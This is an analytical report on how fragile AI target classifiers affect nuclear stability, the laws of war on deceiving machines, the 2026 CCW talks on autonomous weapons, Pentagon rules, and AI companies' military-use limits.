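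The closest large experiment, a wargame with 580 players reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), concerned hacking rather than deceived classifiers. Players who feared that their own nuclear command systems were vulnerable showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first, though vulnerability did encourage some to automate their systems or delegate authority in advance. Players who were overconfident about their ability to hack the enemy were more dangerous, because they attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. If this carries over to AI, a state that has found a flaw in its rival's classifier may be more dangerous than one that fears a flaw in its own.

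CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a smaller experiment on uncertainty about a rival's AI. Researchers randomly divided 29 experienced players into a group that knew how far a fictional nuclear rival had adopted AI and a group that did not. The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. After large conventional attacks, however, the players who didn't know responded more aggressively, though still without nuclear weapons. CSIS took the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the experiment can't establish that because no group faced a rival without AI. The results do suggest that secrecy about AI can make a conventional war worse.

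### Finding and hiding nuclear missiles

A nuclear power has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, and this deters attack. A state that is sure to suffer retaliation gains little by going first, so S is almost as large as W and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Missiles on trucks and submarines survive because they are hard to find.

AI might make mobile missile launchers easier to find. Drones could watch them continuously, and software could combine the video with other data almost immediately. A state that expected to lose its missiles might then use them early in a crisis. Participants in a RAND working group raised this danger, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). This could happen even if the technology doesn't work, as long as the state believes it does.

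Actually destroying the missiles is much harder. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. Five would survive on average, and the chance that none would is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker would destroy all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. Horowitz adds that knowing a launcher's current location is not enough, because it can move before a weapon arrives. In 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was spotted. He also doubts that underwater drones will soon make submarines easy to find across the oceans, because the drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a great many sensors.

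The owner can also deceive an attacker searching for its launchers. If dummies and disguises cut the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 60 per cent, an average of 40 out of 100 would survive instead of 5. This is the best argument that the weakness of classifiers makes nuclear war less likely.

But missiles that survive because of a secret trick don't necessarily deter an attack. An attacker whose software has missed 40 launchers may attack because it believes it has found them all. To prevent this, the owner has to make the attacker doubt its search, for instance by showing how well the owner's dummies work without revealing which launchers are real. The same methods could help an attacker. Many experts told RAND they worried about an adversary hacking a state's AI, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

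A state that fears losing its missiles could also automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked, but in most of them it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the leadership.

Governments may also find it attractive to automate threats, because fear won't stop a machine from carrying them out. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine Russia invading Estonia and warning NATO not to help, and randomly varied the warning. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. All three samples also provided some evidence, though inconsistent, that automated threats were more credible or effective than threats a person would carry out. Answering a survey is very different from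 facing a nuclear threat, but the results suggest that a government could gain something by giving up control, so even a sensible leader might do it.

### Why fragile AI might encourage caution

Horowitz also sets out the opposite case. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to control escalation themselves. If they know that AI is easy to fool, they should keep it away from decisions that could start a war. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. An attacker should also be cautious, because it can't count on a quick victory if it isn't sure its drones will recognise the enemy's launchers.

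This argument assumes that people know how unreliable their systems are, but often they don't. In 2003 operators of American Patriot missiles trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results. Horowitz also cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't report and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

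The Taiwan Strait game is a more direct test. Before the crisis worsened, the experts had to set rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers told some teams that it was accurate and others that it was not, which had no detectable effect on the rules. With about 24 teams in each group, the game could reliably detect only a very large effect, of around 40 percentage points. Still, the result does not support the idea that people automatically restrict a less reliable weapon. In the second part, after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, the teams' choices depended on whether China escalated.

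Horowitz thinks both sides of the debate could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about the right amount. Users of a military classifier may never reach the last stage because, unlike a calculator, it can become unreliable overnight if an enemy finds a new way to fool it.

Better recognition could also prevent mistakes, since tired and frightened people misidentify targets too. If a nuclear missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in one minute would give them 29. But the benefit depends on the task. Recognising false alarms more reliably makes both sides safer, while a state that gets better at finding hidden missile launchers may become more likely to fire.

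### What the war in Ukraine can show

Russia and Ukraine use thousands of drones a day, some with AI, and nobody has reported a runaway exchange between their machines. This is only weak evidence against the flash-crash argument, because a few extra attacks would be hard to notice in a war. The fighting also cannot show whether AI pushes states from peace into war, because Russia invaded before either army used AI drones on any scale.

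A conventional attack on part of a nuclear force doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones have repeatedly attacked Engels-2, a Russian base for bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and its drones did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate with submarines and long-range missiles. If American drones attacked Chinese launchers, Beijing might reasonably fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

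Autonomy need not make a war much harder to stop once both governments want to stop it. A drone without a radio link can't be recalled, but it soon runs out of fuel, so an order to stop launching would end most attacks within hours. Keeping the peace afterwards could be harder, because if a drone hit a barracks the next day, the victim would have to work out whether someone had ordered the attack, the software had malfunctioned or a third party had deceived it. Investigators had wreckage to examine after the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but their account of the drone's software still took about a month to become public. Leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers might have to decide how to respond within hours.

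## Can law or agreement limit the competition?

Existing law forbids some ways of deceiving a classifier and requires attackers to allow for the others, but no treaty specifically limits autonomy in weapons. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years drafting rules but did not decide whether the rules will be binding. A general ban on autonomous targeting would be very hard to verify. Narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that seek out and attack people, look more useful because investigators could sometimes check compliance after an attack.

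### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought. It has no special rules for autonomous weapons, but its general rules apply to them. Many of those rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts some of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

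The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian bus becomes one only through its use, for instance while it carries troops, and becomes civilian again afterwards. A detector can therefore recognise a bus correctly without establishing whether attacking it is lawful.

The rule of precaution in Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be civilian. A weapon that searches for its own targets gives people much less chance to do either after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, considers that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the commander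 must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, but a later starting point would not help a commander who can no longer contact the drone.

Enemy deception makes that advance judgement harder. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because opponents try to hack and deceive them. A commander who knows the enemy has begun painting its trucks can't simply rely on tests done before then.

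The law treats missed targets and false alarms differently. Failing to detect a disguised army truck breaks no rule. If a drone hits a school bus, the legality of the strike depends on what its users knew and could feasibly have checked. A reasonable mistake is not a war crime, but users who keep launching the same drones after several such mistakes will find it harder to defend the next one as reasonable. They must also reassess the danger if they lower the detection threshold, since this can cause many more civilians to be mistaken for targets.

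When attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to assume the person is one, and it has a similar rule for objects such as houses and schools. It doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these rules. A classifier's confidence score can't settle this, because it is unreliable on unfamiliar images.

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons before adopting them. Human Rights Watch notes in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that many states are already legally bound to do this. Reviewers must ask whether the law would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances. The law forbids a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military objective in the conditions expected in normal use. Those conditions include enemy attempts to deceive the weapon, so a review based only on pictures of undisguised vehicles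 would be incomplete.

If developers retrain a detector every few days, the model in use may behave differently from the one the lawyers approved. Repeating the full review each time would delay updates and give the enemy longer to use paint that fools the current model. A practical compromise would be to approve the retraining procedure once and require each new model to pass a fixed set of tests, including some with pictures of civilian vehicles. Outsiders can't tell whether any state does this, because states don't have to publish their reviews.

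The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is like firing blindly. A strict reading would rule out most neural networks, since researchers still disagree about why small changes to an image fool these networks. A looser reading would require users to know only how often the weapon errs in a given setting. But an error rate measured last week may no longer hold once the enemy has a new pattern that fools the weapon, so deception is a good argument for the stricter reading.

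### Ruses, perfidy and three painted trucks

The law also limits how an enemy may be deceived. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to trust that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that trust. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then shooting. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes the core of perfidy as a deliberate claim to legal protection for hostile purposes.

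Painting a truck to make it unrecognisable is lawful. The stripes on Russian supply trucks are not a sign of protected status, and the treaty lists camouflage as a permitted ruse. If the stripes happened to make a detector classify a truck as a bus, this would not be perfidy unless the painters had intended to exploit a bus's protection.

**A truck patterned so that machines classify it as an ambulance** is a harder case. Suppose soldiers use the disguise to get close to an enemy position and open fire. This would clearly be perfidy if the truck looked like an ambulance to people. But if a person would see only an oddly coloured army truck, lawyers have to decide whether someone can betray the confidence of a machine.

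The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how the law applies to cyber warfare, describes a similar case on which its experts disagreed. An attacker kills an enemy commander by sending harmful code to his pacemaker with false credentials. Most of the experts thought that betraying the computer's confidence was enough for perfidy, but a minority thought that confidence required a human mind.

The majority view fits the purpose of the rule better. Real ambulances are safe only if attackers can trust the signs that identify them. If armies start using ambulance patterns to get past drones, developers will have a reason to make their detectors ignore the ambulance label, and wounded people will be harmed as a result.

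Using the patterned truck only to carry ammunition might not break Article 37, which applies only if someone is killed, injured or captured through the deception. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems, even if nobody is hurt. It clearly covers a painted red cross, but it is unsettled whether it covers a pattern that only a machine would mistake for one.

Russian forces reportedly rebuilt a Ural truck to resemble a civilian dump truck. Feigning civilian status is one of the treaty's examples of perfidy, but the truck was delivering fuel, which does not in itself kill or capture anyone. The Tallinn experts disagreed about a similar case, disguising a military computer network as a civilian one. Most thought it unlawful if it put civilians at greater risk, while a minority thought only the rule on perfidy mattered. By the majority's test, the disguised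 truck is legally doubtful because it gives drone crews a reason to suspect every real dump truck on the road.

**A pattern that makes enemy drones mistake civilian vehicles for military ones** is the most dangerous of the three. It is not perfidy, because it invites attack rather than protection, but Article 51 forbids using the movements of civilians to shield military objectives or to favour military operations. An army that marked civilian trucks so that enemy drones would waste their warheads on them would break this rule. Buying empty trucks and using them as decoys would normally be lawful.

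One could also argue that whoever applied the pattern had attacked the civilians, using the enemy's drone as the weapon. The *Tallinn Manual* defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to cause death, injury or damage. Poisoning training data in a way that made drones hit civilian cars would fit this definition well. Painting a pattern is not a cyber operation, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. In either case, the drone's owner would still have to take every feasible precaution.

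### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years but have not adopted a protocol on any subject since 2003.

Before the review conference of November 2026, most states seemed ready to go further. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The chair of a conference committee had already proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. Austria,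 Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days in 2027 alone, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. The proposal then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

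An expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the drafting should clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states may use under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Drafting a text goes further than another round of discussion, but a state that dislikes the result can block the text or, failing that, the decision to make it binding.

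### Who wants what, and why

The United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, describes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that states could adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. It also argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

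The last argument is plausible for some tasks, such as shooting down missiles over the sea, but weaker for a drone on a road with civilian traffic and an enemy that is changing its appearance. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with a five-year timetable, since the seven states wanted to draft a binding text in one year. A rule about results, such as "no machine may select a person as its target", would also need less updating than a rule about particular software.

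Russia likewise says existing law is enough. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia raised procedural objections and cited its own earlier paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly also said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia would have practical reasons to resist a treaty, since its forces reportedly already use drones that select their own targets.

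China has taken a position between the two camps. In a 2022 paper to the expert group, it supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve through learning. Hardly any real weapon would meet all five conditions. A drone that picks its own targets but does not learn in flight would escape the ban, so China can support a prohibition without giving up the swarms it is developing.

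Ukraine was not among the five states that voted no in October. Kokhanovskyy's complaint about Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack suggests that the country already limits itself. But its army is short of people and faces an opponent that opposes binding rules, so Ukraine has more to lose than most states from a strict treaty. How much it would lose depends largely on how the treaty defines an autonomous weapon. The ICRC does not count a drone as autonomous just because it navigates by itself or locks onto a target that a person has chosen. A treaty with this definition would not affect terminal guidance, only drones that search for targets themselves.

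The states that want binding rules argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Their number depends on how they are counted. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to a binding instrument, but the group gave Edwards a worldwide figure of 130. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts only states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, which number more than 70, up from 42 a year earlier.

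States that support an "instrument" also want very different things from it. When the expert group adopted its report, Turkey said that the report's references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also refused to treat the report as a step towards a binding treaty.

The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced they would leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers might still discourage their use and influence manufacturers, but members that feared an attack by a non-member would be tempted to leave it too.

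### Checking a software setting

Arms control treaties have worked best for things that inspectors can count. American and Soviet inspectors could count the other side's missiles and watch it destroy its launchers. Counting drones would not reveal which ones need a person's approval for each attack, because that can depend on software alone.

Inspectors could examine the software instead. If 1 per cent of a large fleet had a forbidden search mode, checking 300 drones at random would find at least one of them with a probability of

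1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But the owner could install the search mode the day after the inspectors left. A thorough inspection would also give a rival the detector's design and weights, which it would need for a white-box attack that calculates patterns to fool the drones. Even an honest state would therefore have a reason to refuse inspection.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution to these problems. Each weapon system would record what its operator saw and did in every attack. The state would keep the recording but deposit a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone altered the file, the code calculated from it would change. If another state challenged an attack, investigators could ask for the recording and check it against the deposited code.

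This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards, and it would reveal only the disputed attack. However, a state could leave some attacks out of the system. The recording also couldn't show whether an operator who approved 60 targets in ten minutes had examined them.

Examining wreckage is another way to check compliance. The Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, and its computer held a list of target types. Such evidence comes too late for the victims and depends on the computer surviving, but it can expose a pattern of violations. This method works best if the rule forbids something that leaves traces, such as a detector trained to find people.

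### Narrower limits

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The reason is that a person's legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected, and software would have to recognise this from movement and posture. The reported Ukrainian test of 2024, in which the drones were to attack everything they detected, would have broken such a ban.

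The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier drafts by the expert group included this limit, but the draft of July 2026 did not. Under this limit, an autonomous drone could not search for fuel tanks at a petrol station, since these are civilian unless an army is using them. But the limit would also give armies a reason to disguise their vehicles, because an army truck that looked civilian would be safer from these drones than one in army green. Most armies would probably accept the limit only if they could still attack such trucks with a person in control.

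Limiting the area a drone may search and how long it may search reduces the number of civilians it can encounter. Suppose a drone wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and 100 of them pass each hour. If it meets no military target, the chance that it flags at least one civilian vehicle is about 22 per cent in 15 minutes and 87 per cent in two hours. A time limit therefore helps, although a short search of a crowded street could endanger more civilians than a long search of an empty field. Small drones can't fly for long anyway, so their owners would lose little by accepting a time limit. The limit would do the most good if it also covered mines and drones that can wait on the ground, because they can stay active for longer.

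Under an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, states were to refrain from acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law, but could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. Defenders need real weapons to learn how to defeat them, but the exception would also give a state that wanted to keep a forbidden weapon an excuse to own a few and the software to make more.

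Human control of nuclear launch has the widest support among the major powers. Britain, France and the United States committed to it in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify these promises, but each government has reason to keep them because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. The promises don't cover the software that warns of an attack or looks for hidden missiles, so a president could fully control the launch and still act on a classifier's mistake.

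Hotlines could help with mistakes that machines have already made. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 that states agree on how to handle incidents with autonomous systems, on the model of the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid collisions. After an unexplained strike, one government could tell the other that it had not ordered an attack and that it had grounded the same type of drone. The other side would have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the strike could give the same explanation. Grounding the drones would be more convincing than an apology, because the government would lose the use of them and the other side could observe that they were grounded.

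A hotline is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But hotlines cost little, require no inspection and don't make either side's drones easier to fool, so states needn't wait for a treaty to set them up.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must approve every attack, although people often read it that way. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

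The directive deals with deception more directly than most of the Geneva texts. It requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive enemies who use realistic countermeasures. A detector that had never been exposed to painted or disguised vehicles should fail this test. The directive also requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions.

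A directive is much easier to change than a treaty. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the whole text without asking Congress. Tan argued in July 2026 that the directive's definitions did not need an overhaul, but others wanted to change the rules. The directive also gives other states little reassurance, because they can't see how the reviewers apply it.

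### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI companies have set their own limits on weapons, but several have since relaxed them. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024.

Anthropic's military contracts barred customers from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass spying on Americans. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such terms. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth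 declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company disagreed and was considering further review. The ruling left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work on them.

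The dispute was partly about who should set the limits. The Pentagon can argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. Anthropic can answer that a company need not sell its product for every legal purpose, particularly one it considers unsafe for that product. A contract permitting "any lawful use" could allow autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically bans them. If governments adopted a binding ban, the same terms would exclude whatever it covered.

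An AI company's refusal to supply a military can delay a project or raise its cost, but the military can look for another supplier. Refusal also has little effect on the detectors in cheap drones, which are usually small models such as YOLO that an army can download and train on its own footage without an AI company's permission.
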